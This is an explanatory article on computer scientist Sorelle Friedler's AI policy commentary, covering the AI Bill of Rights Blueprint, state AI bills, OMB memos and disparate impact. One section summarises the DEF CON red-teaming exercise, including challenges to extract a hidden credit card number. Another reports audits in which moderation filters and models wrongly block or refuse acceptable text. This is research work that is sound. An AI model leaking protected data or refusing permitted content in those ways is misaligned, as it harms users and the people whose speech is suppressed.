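# Sorelle Friedler's AI policy commentary after the White House, including work at Brookings

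## From the White House to Brookings: the background

Sorelle Friedler is a computer scientist at Haverford College in Pennsylvania who studies how software can treat people unfairly and how to detect it. In 2021 and 2022 Friedler worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president on science and technology, and helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Blueprint is non-binding guidance that OSTP published in October 2022 on the protections people should have when automated systems affect them. The term "automated system" is deliberately broad and covers any software, simple or complex, that makes or helps make a decision about people. Friedler has since written, usually with co-authors, about how to put such protections into practice, and holds a nonresident fellowship at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.

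### Posts and dates

Friedler's early work had little to do with policy. According to Friedler's curriculum vitae (2025), the doctoral thesis, at the University of Maryland in 2010, was on geometric algorithms for objects in motion. Friedler then spent two years as a software engineer at Google before taking a teaching post at Haverford, and now holds a named chair there. Friedler turned to fairness in the mid-2010s, co-founded the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), an academic meeting on the social effects of computing, and co-chaired its program committee in 2018.

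Friedler joined OSTP in July 2021 as assistant director for data and democracy while on leave from Haverford College, according to the college's *Sorelle Friedler Joins White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*. Swarthmore College's *Sorelle Friedler ’04 Joins White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* describes her as the first person at OSTP to hold a title with that focus. The Ford and MacArthur foundations supported the work with grants of about $185,000 and $189,000.

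Friedler's White House post ended in December 2022, according to a curriculum vitae that doesn't give the day. Friedler was still a White House official when speaking at Brookings on 5 December, so any account that puts the departure earlier in 2022 is wrong. Friedler's colleague and frequent co-author Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist, did leave earlier. Venkatasubramanian had recently finished a 15-month OSTP appointment when Justin Hendrix conducted the October 2022 interview *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.

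The Brookings fellowship began in October 2024, nearly two years after the White House post ended. From June to December 2023, Friedler was a senior policy fellow at Data & Society, a research institute. Friedler's first co-written articles for the Brookings website, including a March 2023 piece on state AI bills, were therefore outside contributions.

A nonresident fellow keeps a main job elsewhere. Brookings' *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) requires nonresident affiliates to disclose their outside activities every year and to file a conflict-of-interest form with each piece they submit for publication. They do outside work in a personal capacity and may not present it as Brookings' own. Brookings' older *Summary of Conflict of Interest Rules for Non-Resident Scholars* (2016) requires a resident scholar or another designated reviewer to check whatever a nonresident wants to post on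 the website, and requires nonresidents who testify before Congress to use their primary affiliation. Neither document mentions pay or hours, so there is no good basis for calling the fellowship unpaid.

### What the Blueprint asks for

OSTP published the Blueprint on 4 October 2022. In the announcement, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, described a year of panels, listening sessions and meetings in which hundreds of people took part, from high school students to chief executives. The document itself is OSTP's and not a statement of Friedler's personal views, even where Friedler drafted it. It sets out five protections:

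- Safe and effective systems: developers should test a system before release and monitor it afterwards, and should be prepared not to deploy it at all.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections: the people who design and use a system should check whether it disadvantages any legally protected group without justification, and correct it if it does.
- Data privacy: a system should collect only the data it strictly needs, and people should have a say in how others use data about them.
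- Notice and explanation: people should know when an automated system is in use and understand how and why it contributed to a result that affects them.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can quickly put a mistake right.

The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* covers more than AI. Under its two-part test, the protections apply to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. This includes a crude formula that cuts a disabled person's hours of home care, but probably not a far more sophisticated system that recommends films. Friedler explained at Brookings that OSTP defined the scope by impact because technical choices change too quickly to base a definition on them.

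The Blueprint is fairly specific about discrimination. OSTP asked for "disparity testing", a comparison of a system's results across demographic groups, before deployment and during use. It also asked for protection against proxies, which are data such as postcodes that can stand in for race even when nobody records race. An independent evaluator should then report the results in an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of whether a system works, whom it may harm and how its operators will reduce that harm. A technical companion gives similar detail for all five protections, with examples of past failures and existing good practice. Friedler suggested that engineers and policymakers use the companion's expectations as a checklist.

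### How a non-binding document takes effect

OSTP states on the second page of the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) that it does not intend the document to create any enforceable right. For example, a tenant rejected by a screening algorithm cannot sue the landlord under the Blueprint. Its protections take effect only if someone writes them into a legally binding document.

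The Brookings event of 5 December 2022 was mainly about how that might happen. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), Friedler presented the document and then joined a panel with Alex Engler of Brookings, Harlan Yu of the technology and civil rights group Upturn, and Jerome Greco, a digital forensics attorney at the Legal Aid Society in New York. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings moderated. Friedler did not claim that the principles were new, since many companies had already published their own. OSTP hoped to add the political weight of the White House and some practical detail, and Friedler pointed to federal agencies that were already using their existing powers.

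Most of those agency actions took the form of guidance and rules. Guidance explains how an agency interprets existing law, while a final regulation can impose new duties. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2022), published with the Blueprint, promised guidance from the housing department on tenant-screening algorithms that may violate the Fair Housing Act. The health department had already proposed a rule to prohibit discrimination by algorithms in clinical decisions.

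Engler thought this sector-by-sector approach produced better policy than a single law for all algorithms, because agencies know their fields and the people in them. But it depends on each agency's willingness: "if the agency doesn't want to do it, you get nothing". An executive order from the first Trump administration had asked agencies to describe their authority over algorithms, and by Engler's account nearly all of them ignored it; the health department was the exception. Engler had made a similar complaint about the Blueprint in Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*. Engler told the audience that there was very little on insurance or educational access and almost nothing on law enforcement.

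Government procurement avoids part of this problem. Without a new statute, an agency can write a requirement such as disparity testing into a contract, and a company that wants the sale has to meet it. The administration said it would develop policies for buying AI along these lines, and Federal News Network featured the plan prominently in its report of the event. However, contract terms apply only to companies that sell to the government.

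Agencies can also enforce existing laws. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had confirmed that a lender must give a rejected applicant specific and accurate reasons even when a complex model made the assessment, so a lender cannot avoid this by claiming its software is too opaque to explain. Yu cited a settlement with Meta over how it chose audiences for housing advertisements, and argued that the bureau and the Federal Trade Commission could tackle discrimination with their powers against unfair practices, which they had not used for that purpose before. Engler was concerned about access to evidence, since some agencies can demand a company's data, code and models, while others have to enforce the law without seeing how the system works.

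Greco gave the most concrete account of how enforcement through the courts can fail. Police run a photograph through facial recognition software and put the suggested person's picture in a photo array. If a witness picks that person out, prosecutors rely on the witness and never offer the software match as evidence, so the defence gets no hearing on the match and has nobody to cross-examine about it. Greco could challenge the identification procedure but not the match that had put the client's picture in the array.

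When Turner Lee turned to what companies should do, Friedler said they should act before anyone has to litigate. Friedler's models were product safety and ordinary software engineering, where testing and monitoring are already standard. Friedler wanted companies to add disparity testing and think harder about how a person gets help when a system goes wrong, but conceded that some of these practices are tricky to do well. This is a reasonable but limited reply to Greco, because it relies on companies and agencies choosing to do the work, so Engler's point about willingness still applies.

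The remaining option is legislation. A Senate staffer in the audience asked whether the White House had partners in Congress. The speaker who answered, very probably Friedler, said that privacy law, transparency bills and sector-specific bills would all be necessary. (The transcript attributes this answer to Turner Lee, but Turner Lee then thanks the speaker.) Engler did not expect one law to "solve" AI and thought agencies would also need money and staff. Engler said the Department of Education had only a handful of people working on the subject. Another audience member was more hopeful, recalling that a 1973 federal report on computers and citizens' rights had led almost immediately to the Privacy Act of 1974.

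Two of the panel's objections concerned the Blueprint's content and would remain even if Congress enacted it word for word. Yu and Greco both criticised what they read as an exemption for law enforcement and national security. The criticism is hard to dismiss, because Nelson and colleagues had said the people the Blueprint was for included fathers whom police had wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Yu attributed the exemption to political constraints and still considered the document a major step forward. Greco feared that an explicit exemption would embolden the agencies it covered.

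Greco also doubted that a human in the loop, meaning a person who can override the software, offers much protection. A judge who follows a sentencing tool's advice can blame the tool if things turn out badly, but a judge who overrides it takes the blame alone. The Blueprint's fifth protection asks for training and timely human review, but training does little to change the incentives Greco described.

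### Disparate impact: a worked example

Employment law shows how an existing statute can apply to an algorithm. Suppose an employer's software selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interviews. Nobody programmed the software to favor men, and it may not have had data on applicants' sex, so intentional discrimination would be hard to prove. But under the doctrine of disparate impact, a rule that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The doctrine dates from the Supreme Court's 1971 *Griggs* decision, long before hiring software, and it can apply to software because it starts from results rather than motives.

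The usual first step is a ratio of selection rates:

30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The software would have had to pass 40 women to reach 0.8 here.

A ratio of 0.6 does not prove that the employer broke the law, because the four-fifths rule is an initial screening tool, as *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) explains, and an employer can still defend a selection method by showing that it is consistent with business necessity. If the software screened for a licence that the job requires, the gap might be lawful. Even at the first stage of a case, the claimant needs a suitable comparison population, a causal link and a proper statistical test, and *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues that the ratio is not such a test.

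If the software had passed 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio would still be 0.6 and the rule would flag the employer, even though chance could easily produce a difference of two people. With 10,000 applicants in each group and pass rates of 50% for men and 42% for women, the ratio would be 0.84 and the rule would clear the employer, even though chance can't plausibly explain why 800 fewer women passed.

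Friedler's research dealt with this body of law years before the Blueprint. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), which appeared at a data-mining conference in 2015, Feldman, Friedler, Moeller, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian treated the 80% rule as a computer science problem. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian later worked on the Blueprint at OSTP. They and their colleagues asked whether one can guarantee, from a data set alone, that no algorithm trained on it will have a disparate impact. Their test measures how well the remaining data predict membership of the protected group. If they predict it poorly, an algorithm has little basis for discriminating, even by proxy. The paper also offers ways to alter data that predict membership well until they no longer do.

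This method tests an algorithm's outcomes without examining its code, so companies can keep their software proprietary, which the authors considered an advantage. It partly addresses Engler's worry about agencies that cannot demand code, though those agencies would still need the data.

The authors noted that disparate impact is not in itself illegal and that the Supreme Court has resisted any rigid formula for it. They still named the ratio "disparate impact", a shorthand that has caused trouble since. Watkins and Chen (2024) traced its spread through the software toolkits that engineers use to check for fairness, where the ratio can be mistaken for the legal concept. As recently as August 2026, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* called the four-fifths rule the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact, which overstates its role. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw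 Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the federal employment commission has moved to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule, so its official standing is in doubt. The Blueprint's principle on discrimination avoids the difficulty by calling for disparity testing and mitigation without setting a numerical threshold.

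## 2023 and 2024: how to put protections into practice

Three months after leaving the White House, Friedler was writing about one way to make such protections binding: state law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, had just introduced AB 331, a bill against algorithmic discrimination, and legislators in other states had drafts of their own. In Brookings' *How California and other states are tackling AI legislation*, which appeared in March 2023, Friedler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Alex Engler argued that an effective state law needs four elements:

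1. Its scope includes any technology that makes, informs or supports a critical decision.
2. It requires algorithmic impact assessments in advance, with transparency about what they find.
3. It covers both government and private use.
4. It gives clear enforcement authority to agencies sector by sector, and considers letting them set requirements before anyone comes to harm.

The first element follows the Blueprint in defining scope by impact. It applies to software that affects a "consequential decision". In *State Governance Considerations on AI*, a set of slides for Maryland legislators from about October 2023, Friedler offered AB 331's definition of that term as a model. The definition covers any decision with a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on someone's life, and lists examples from pay and hiring to parole and voting.

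Friedler and her co-authors wanted impact assessments of AI systems to answer the question, "Do they work, and do they work for everyone?" They wanted companies and agencies to tell people when an algorithm is involved in an important decision about them, and to publish parts of the assessment. They argued, partly on commercial grounds, that published assessments would help buyers of AI tools, who were dealing with exaggerated promises and routine failures, tell good products from bad ones. Seven states and the District of Columbia already had draft bills that required assessments, though the drafts differed on how much disclosure they would require.

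Bills in Connecticut and Vermont applied only to government. Such bills are easier to enforce because a state can manage its own agencies through internal guidance. But the authors thought hiring software should meet the same standard whether a government or a company uses it, and covering private use raises the question of who makes companies comply. AB 331 included a private right of action, which lets individuals sue when someone violates their rights. The authors called this a key protection, but said that a regulator is needed to provide detailed guidance and protect people before violations occur.

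They wanted that regulator to be an existing agency where possible, such as a health agency for medical software or a labor department for hiring tools, because, as Engler had said at the Brookings event, these agencies know their fields. Since few of them know much about algorithms, a technical office would work alongside them. Vermont had set up something similar, and Connecticut legislators had proposed it. Some agencies might later hire their own specialists, and legislatures would need to extend agencies' legal powers where they fell short.

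Several states were considering a study commission as a first step. The authors did not object to studying the problem, but they expected delays if lawmakers waited for a commission, and some measures, such as transparency requirements, already had broad support. They recommended adopting those measures while the study was under way. Friedler was blunter with the Maryland legislators: "Don't set up a task force! Pick something specific instead." The slides suggested limits on workplace surveillance, or a ban on police use of software that claims to read emotions.

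### Illustration: one hiring formula

Suppose a hospital ranks applicants for nursing jobs with a formula. The formula adds 10 points for each year of experience and subtracts 20 for a career gap longer than six months, and everyone who scores 50 or more gets an interview. A nurse with six years' experience scores 60 and gets an interview, but a nurse with the same experience who also spent a year at home with a baby scores 40 and doesn't.

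Although the formula is simple, it is in scope because it decides who gets an interview. Before using it, the hospital would have to check whether the score predicts who does the job well, whether the penalty for gaps falls mainly on women, and whether there is any evidence that a gap makes someone a worse nurse. Without such evidence, the hospital should drop the penalty. Applicants would know that a formula ranks them, and the public could read at least part of the assessment.

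A county hospital and a private one would have the same duties. The state labor department would write the rules for hiring tools and check that employers follow them. It could call in the technical office if the hospital replaced its formula with a model that is harder to understand.

If the law offered only a right to sue, the second nurse would have to find out that the formula existed, work out that it caused the rejection, and hire a lawyer, all after the job had gone to someone else.

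### Objections

The nurse example also shows why a business might dislike the first element. If this formula needs an impact assessment, a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience may need one too. The authors replied that regulating by impact leaves companies free to choose their technology and keeps the law from going out of date. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), which Friedler wrote with UCLA law professor Andrew Selbst, returns to the point, citing a health risk score for veterans that uses logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method, and still has a high impact. This is a good reason not to exempt simple software, but it doesn't settle how much influence software must have on a decision before the law applies, and "makes, informs or supports" requires very little.

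The authors said less about compliance costs, and didn't estimate the cost of an assessment or discuss whether small firms should have lighter duties. A company operating in many states might also have to work with many definitions. Some legislators were trying to prevent that. Axios' *California leads the country in AI regulation* (2023) reported that about 90 legislators and staff from roughly 30 states were meeting every two weeks to write a common template.

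The article itself raises the objection that agencies may lack expertise, and it proposes the technical office as the answer. The office is a sensible answer if the legislature funds it. But a small central team could easily become a bottleneck once the health, housing and labor departments all need its help, and the article doesn't say how large the office should be.

### What the legislatures did

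AB 331 failed within two months of the article. It passed two committees before the Assembly Appropriations Committee stopped it, according to Capitol Weekly's *AB 331 a lesson for future regulation of automated decision tools*. FastDemocracy's *AB 331* dates that decision to 18 May 2023 and the bill's formal death to January 2024.

Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2024 with AB 2930. The bill would have required developers to submit impact assessments to the state's Civil Rights Department and imposed a $25,000 fine per violation for the use of discriminatory AI, according to KQED's *How California lawmakers' AI bills could set a new code of conduct*. A Senate committee then narrowed the bill to employment, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it.

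The next version, AB 1018, passed the Assembly and two Senate committees in 2025. Bauer-Kahan then delayed it until 2026 to allow more talks with the governor and more than 70 opponents, LAist reported. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the delay partly to the industry's concerns. By the end of 2025, three years of work on a general law had produced no statute.

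On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which applies to discipline and dismissal at work. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, explained shortly before the signing that an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for such a decision. An employer who relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the result and must tell the worker afterwards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom also signed AB 1883, which Alajaji (2026), in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, grouped with SB 947 as a protection against automated decisions and surveillance at work. Friedler had suggested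 workplace surveillance to Maryland as one of several starting points, though nothing connects the slides to the California law.

Other states adopted parts of the scheme. Colorado's AI Act, as signed in 2024, covered consequential decisions in several sectors and required impact assessments, but it left enforcement to the attorney general alone, and in 2025 the legislature postponed its start date. Maryland passed a law requiring a governance document for AI, but only for the state's own use of it. None of these laws has all four elements.

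The biggest retreat has been on how much influence software must have over a decision to be covered. The 2023 article would have covered software that merely supports a decision. Under AB 2930, a tool had to make the decision or be a "controlling factor" in it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930* (2024). SB 947 applies only when an employer relies solely or primarily on the software. A higher threshold addresses the objection about trivial spreadsheets, but it gives employers a reason to add a person who approves whatever the software recommends. At the Brookings event, Jerome Greco had already doubted that such a person offers much protection.

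### What red-teaming can test

Red-teaming was a popular alternative to impact assessment in 2023. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system produce unwanted results so that its developers can fix the flaws. Militaries developed the practice, and computer security engineers adopted it. In May 2023 the White House announced that leading developers of language models would have their models tested in a public red-teaming exercise at DEF CON, a large annual security conference. Researchers from Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance observed the exercise.

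Their findings appeared that October in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief Friedler wrote with Ranjit Singh, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Jacob Metcalf and Brian J. Chen. According to the brief, more than 2,200 people tested eight models in 50-minute slots. The organisers had fixed 21 challenges in advance and grouped them by the Blueprint's principles. One was to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, and another was to get it to claim a professional qualification, such as being a licensed therapist. Each challenge drew more than 1,000 submissions, and judges accepted about half of all submissions as showing a real vulnerability.

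Everyone in the room was trying to make the models fail, so that half isn't an error rate for ordinary use. It does show that volunteers could find many failures quickly when they knew what to look for. Because the list was fixed, the exercise could not find kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated, and some participants said that it therefore wasn't red-teaming at all.

According to the brief, red-teaming works when everyone can agree on what counts as a flaw, but not when the outcome is complex or contested. It also needs outsiders with full access to the system, other methods of assessment alongside it, and an organisation with the plans and money to fix what the testers find. It doesn't work as a seal of approval, because testers can only judge a system on the tests they ran.

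Fairness is the brief's main example of a contested outcome, unlike whether a credit card number appears on the screen, which is a simple matter of fact. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a licence, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women have one. Software that selects exactly the licensed applicants makes no mistakes, but it selects women at two-thirds the rate of men, below the four-fifths threshold. To select 50 of each, it would have to reject 10 licensed men and accept 10 unlicensed women. Whether the software passes depends on which idea of fairness the tester started with, and more testing won't settle which idea to use.

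In practice, a red-teamer also usually submits a single bad output, and one applicant's result can't show either group's selection rate. Even with an agreed definition, the right tool would be a comparison across groups, like the disparity testing in the Blueprint. Some kinds of discrimination do fit a pass-or-fail test. One of the DEF CON challenges was to make a model assert that people of a certain group are less valuable than others, which a judge can recognise.

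The brief recommends that organisations use red-teaming together with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation. It also recommends that they give outsiders transparent access to the system, be explicit about what an exercise can and can't assess and, before the exercise starts, have the staff and money in place to fix problems.

Friedler and colleagues drew on fieldwork, interviews and earlier research to argue that other methods handle complex social harms better than red-teaming. This is an informed judgement, because they did not run a red team and an audit on the same system. Practitioners have since reported similar limits. Microsoft's red team wrote in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that such harms are pervasive but difficult to measure.

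### The Biden executive order

President Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 30 October 2023. Two days later, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published a draft memo on how federal agencies should use AI. An OMB memo binds federal agencies but does not directly bind private companies.

Friedler responded to both documents in *How the AI Executive Order and OMB memo introduce accountability* (2023), written with Janet Haven, executive director of Data & Society, and Brian J. Chen, its policy director. The three were mostly pleased. They welcomed "hard accountability" in place of voluntary commitments, and the focus on current harms rather than existential risk. They also warned that only Congress could make the protections last, because the next president could undo them. President Trump revoked the order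 in January 2025.

Their sharpest criticism concerned generative AI. The order required companies that build the most advanced models to test them by red-teaming and report the results to the government. Friedler, Haven and Chen thought the idea useful but the details poor:

- The testing covered only national defence and critical infrastructure, including cybersecurity and bioweapons, while public concern about generative AI went much wider.
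- The order's drafters appeared to have copied the definitions of which models must comply from a policy document by OpenAI and others. The thresholds for model size had little justification, and new technology could make them obsolete.
- Red-teaming was the only accountability mechanism, when it works best alongside others.

The first of these resulted partly from the president's limited powers. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial production for national defence, and the authors accepted that the White House had few other ways to compel private companies. The third applies the red-teaming brief's main point to an actual policy, and it is harder to excuse. The draft OMB memo, which the authors preferred, required several kinds of check and applied them equally to generative and other AI.

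They also listed what the order left out. It deferred rules for national security systems, banned no specific practices, and set no requirements for cities and states that receive federal grants. They asked who would carry out the instructions, which ran to well over 100 pages across the two documents.

### The 2024 OMB memos

Some of Friedler's praise in 2023 was for a draft memo that Friedler had worked on. The biography on Tech Policy Press' *Sorelle Friedler* mentions a contribution to "policy governing the federal use of AI", and an author's note in the article by Friedler and Selbst identifies the policy as this memo. The note dates the contribution to Friedler's time at OSTP, which ended almost a year before the draft appeared. This timing is plausible because a 2020 law had already required OMB to write guidance on AI.

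OMB issued the final memo, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. Friedler and Selbst show that it follows the Blueprint closely and that some sentences on testing are nearly identical. The memo applies to AI that affects people's rights or safety, and OMB gave agencies a list of uses to presume covered as a starting point. AI counts as affecting rights only if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision, which is again narrower than the 2023 article's wording.

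An agency with a covered system had to follow minimum practices. It first wrote an impact assessment, which described the system's intended purpose, expected benefit and risks, and showed that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. The agency then tested the system in conditions as close as possible to real use. If it couldn't see the vendor's code, it could query the system and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it and train its operators.

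For systems that affected rights, agencies also had to look for and reduce discrimination, consult the groups affected, and notify people who received an adverse decision. They had to provide human review and, in some cases, a way to opt out. An agency that couldn't meet the minimum practices by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

A second memo, M-24-18, followed in September 2024 and dealt with procurement. It required agencies to make sure that any AI they bought for such uses complied with the first memo. Friedler, Haven and Chen had predicted that strict purchasing rules would change how vendors build and test their products.

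Friedler and Selbst call documents like these "intermediate instruments" because they turn general principles into tasks that an agency can carry out and OMB can check. The tasks have to be general enough to cover both software that detects invasive bullfrogs and software that estimates a veteran's risk of suicide. Canadian agencies instead fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score, and a higher score brings stricter procedures. The questionnaire may be simpler to complete, but an agency can offset one kind of risk with a precaution against another, whereas OMB's minimum practices were mandatory unless the agency had a waiver. Friedler and Selbst don't say which approach is better.

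OMB left most of the judgement to the agencies, partly because its one technical office could not oversee more than 2,000 uses of AI. The first reports, due after the November 2024 election, show how much then depended on the agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 145 systems that affected rights or safety and took extensions for almost all of them, but it assessed the rest thoroughly. It reported that doctors might rely too heavily on the score from its suicide-risk model and that the model's performance was declining.

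The Department of Justice reported 140 such systems and took no extensions. It listed the key risks as "None" for every system in use that it had to assess. These included biometric systems, which are known for bias, and ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector whose false alarms are described in a report the department had funded. Friedler and Selbst concede that by relying on agencies in this way, the memo may have "kicked the can to future administrations on oversight more than intended".

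## 2025 and 2026: responses to the Trump administration's AI policy

Donald Trump's administration soon became responsible for the oversight that the 2024 memo had left to future administrations. After revoking the Biden order, Trump signed his own on 23 January 2025, which began a review of the policies that agencies had adopted under Biden's. OMB issued two replacement memos on 3 April, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, a much broader strategy for innovation, infrastructure and foreign policy. Friedler's main public response was to the plan's provision on what the government should expect the AI systems it buys to say.

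### The new OMB memos

Much of the 2024 procedure survived. An agency still has to test a high-risk system before using it, document an impact assessment, monitor how the system performs, and provide a meaningful opportunity for a person to intervene. It can still waive some of these requirements, but must disclose any waiver publicly. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) compares the two sets of memos and finds the continuity more striking than the change. (It dates the new memos 15 April, which is 12 days late.)

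OMB merged the old categories of AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into one, "high-impact AI", and gave agencies until April 2026 to bring those systems into compliance or shut them down. Its list of examples no longer includes some election uses or the copying of a person's likeness without consent. Under the purchasing memo, vendors may not train commercial models on non-public government data unless the agency explicitly agrees, and agencies should "maximize" their use of American AI.

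The procedure can fairly be described as continuous. But the 2024 memo also had a separate duty to look for discrimination and reduce it, which was one of the parts closest to the Blueprint. The Brookings comparison doesn't mention this duty, so it isn't evidence that the duty survived. There is also reason for caution about how the procedure works in practice, because under the old memo the Justice Department met the deadline but listed no key risks for any system it assessed.

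As the Brookings article notes, the new terms apply to vendors only when they are included in a contract or in the federal purchasing regulations. The article also suggested that the forthcoming Action Plan might continue in the same direction, but the plan took a quite different approach to procurement.

### Friedler's objection to the Action Plan

The plan calls for the government to buy AI that "objectively reflects truth rather than social engineering agendas". *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025), which Friedler co-wrote, describes the resulting policy as contracting only for language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral".

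Friedler replied the following week in a collection of short pieces by Brookings scholars. Friedler (2025), in *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, agreed with the plan's stated goal of encouraging freedom of speech as more people use AI to communicate, but objected that the plan interferes with private companies' decisions about speech.

Friedler argued that every AI company makes such decisions. Companies carry out some of them through their choice of training data and methods, and others through content moderation systems, software that filters the model's output before the user sees it. They commonly try to block child sexual abuse material, very violent content and hateful speech, and some also restrict religious, financial or political speech. They draw these lines according to the law, social norms and their own goals. Friedler conceded that the results can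 seem flawed, and gave an example from her own research. But she argued that the government should not make these decisions, "whether by prohibiting content or requiring it". She found this provision "remarkably heavy-handed" for a plan that mostly removes regulation.

That principle is too broad if read literally, because the law already prohibits child sexual abuse material, and Friedler did not object to companies filtering it for legal reasons. The principle is more plausible if it covers only lawful speech. For example, a company might reasonably allow a violent story that a competitor would block.

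### The research on moderation

Friedler's example came from a series of audits with Danaë Metaxa of the University of Pennsylvania and several students. The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike prompted the first audit. The researchers asked ChatGPT to write television scripts, and it often refused, citing OpenAI's content guidelines.

To test this at scale, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, collected 3,309 synopses of first-season episodes from 100 popular American shows. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a script from each synopsis, then ran the scripts through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate program that scores a text from 0 to 1 on eleven kinds of undesired content and flags it if any score passes a threshold. The researchers worked out that the threshold for violence was about 0.62. They also tested 81 real scripts.

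The endpoint flagged 69% of the real scripts, 18.6% of GPT-3.5's scripts and 17.2% of GPT-4's. Among the real scripts, it flagged half of those rated TV-PG and 71% of those rated TV-14, although OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13. Violence was the most common reason for flagging.

Two details make these figures less dramatic. Real scripts averaged about 11,700 words, while the generated ones averaged fewer than 600 in a pilot, so real scripts had many more chances to set off the filter. Also, ChatGPT at the time sometimes removed a flagged response and sometimes only added a warning, and the researchers' data can't distinguish the two.

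At Brookings, Friedler gave the example that OpenAI's system is likely to disallow even PG-rated animated superhero violence. The audit supports the general point about television violence better than it supports this example. The superhero shows with the most flagged scripts were live-action series such as *Luke Cage* and *Daredevil*, and the animated shows scored high mainly for harassment.

In the second study, *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) examined whose stories a filter is most likely to block. They tested moderation tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Jigsaw, as well as Llama Guard, a version of Meta's Llama model for moderation. They used about 544,000 short texts, mostly online comments, and about 24,000 longer ones, including plots of films and television episodes. They judged the filters'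 decisions on the plots by age ratings, so blocking the plot summary of a film rated PG-13 or lower counted as a mistake.

For each of nine identity groups, they calculated:

speech suppression = (rate of wrongly flagged text about the group) ÷ (rate of wrongly flagged text overall)

A value of 1 means the filter wrongly flags acceptable text about the group as often as acceptable text overall. On the longer texts, OpenAI's filter reached 5.05 for text about men. As with the four-fifths rule, the ratio should be read alongside the underlying rates. OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged about 3% of acceptable text overall, so it flagged roughly 15% of acceptable text about men. The corresponding figure for Anthropic's tool was about 25%, because its overall error rate was higher, although its ratio was lower. Jigsaw's tool did best, with a highest value of 1.58, which suggests that other companies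 could reduce the problem too.

Text about non-Christian religions fared worse on all five services, after the researchers allowed for length and other factors. The filters tended to mistakenly flag text about disability as self-harm, text about sexual orientation as sexual content, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful. The researchers also read 50 of the mistakes that OpenAI's filter made on the short texts, and 42 involved political speech.

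These ratios do not prove that a filter reacts to identity itself, because plots about men may contain more fights. Short phrases that differ only in the identity term provide a partial check. On these phrases, OpenAI's filter had a suppression score of zero for men but 3.59 for LGBT people. The identity terms themselves seem to cause some of the suppression of LGBT text, while stories about men probably trigger the filter because of what happens in them.

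The study also measures only one kind of error, wrongly blocking content, so a filter that let everything through would look perfect. It focuses on this error because most safety research looks at the opposite one, and it acknowledges that companies have good reasons to be cautious when AI systems have already harmed people. These figures alone are not enough to set a moderation policy.

Both studies examined systems that change over time. The television audit tested OpenAI's filter in late 2023, and OpenAI replaced that filter within weeks. Dai and colleagues therefore built AI Watchman, which asks models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues and counts the refusals. In the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the articles and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which AI Watchman checks weekly, flagged 2.4%, and violence accounted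 for about four-fifths of those flags. So OpenAI's filter was still sensitive to violence at about the time Friedler wrote the Brookings piece.

The repeated tests also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. GPT-5 then went from refusing no articles on abortion to refusing 20% of them.

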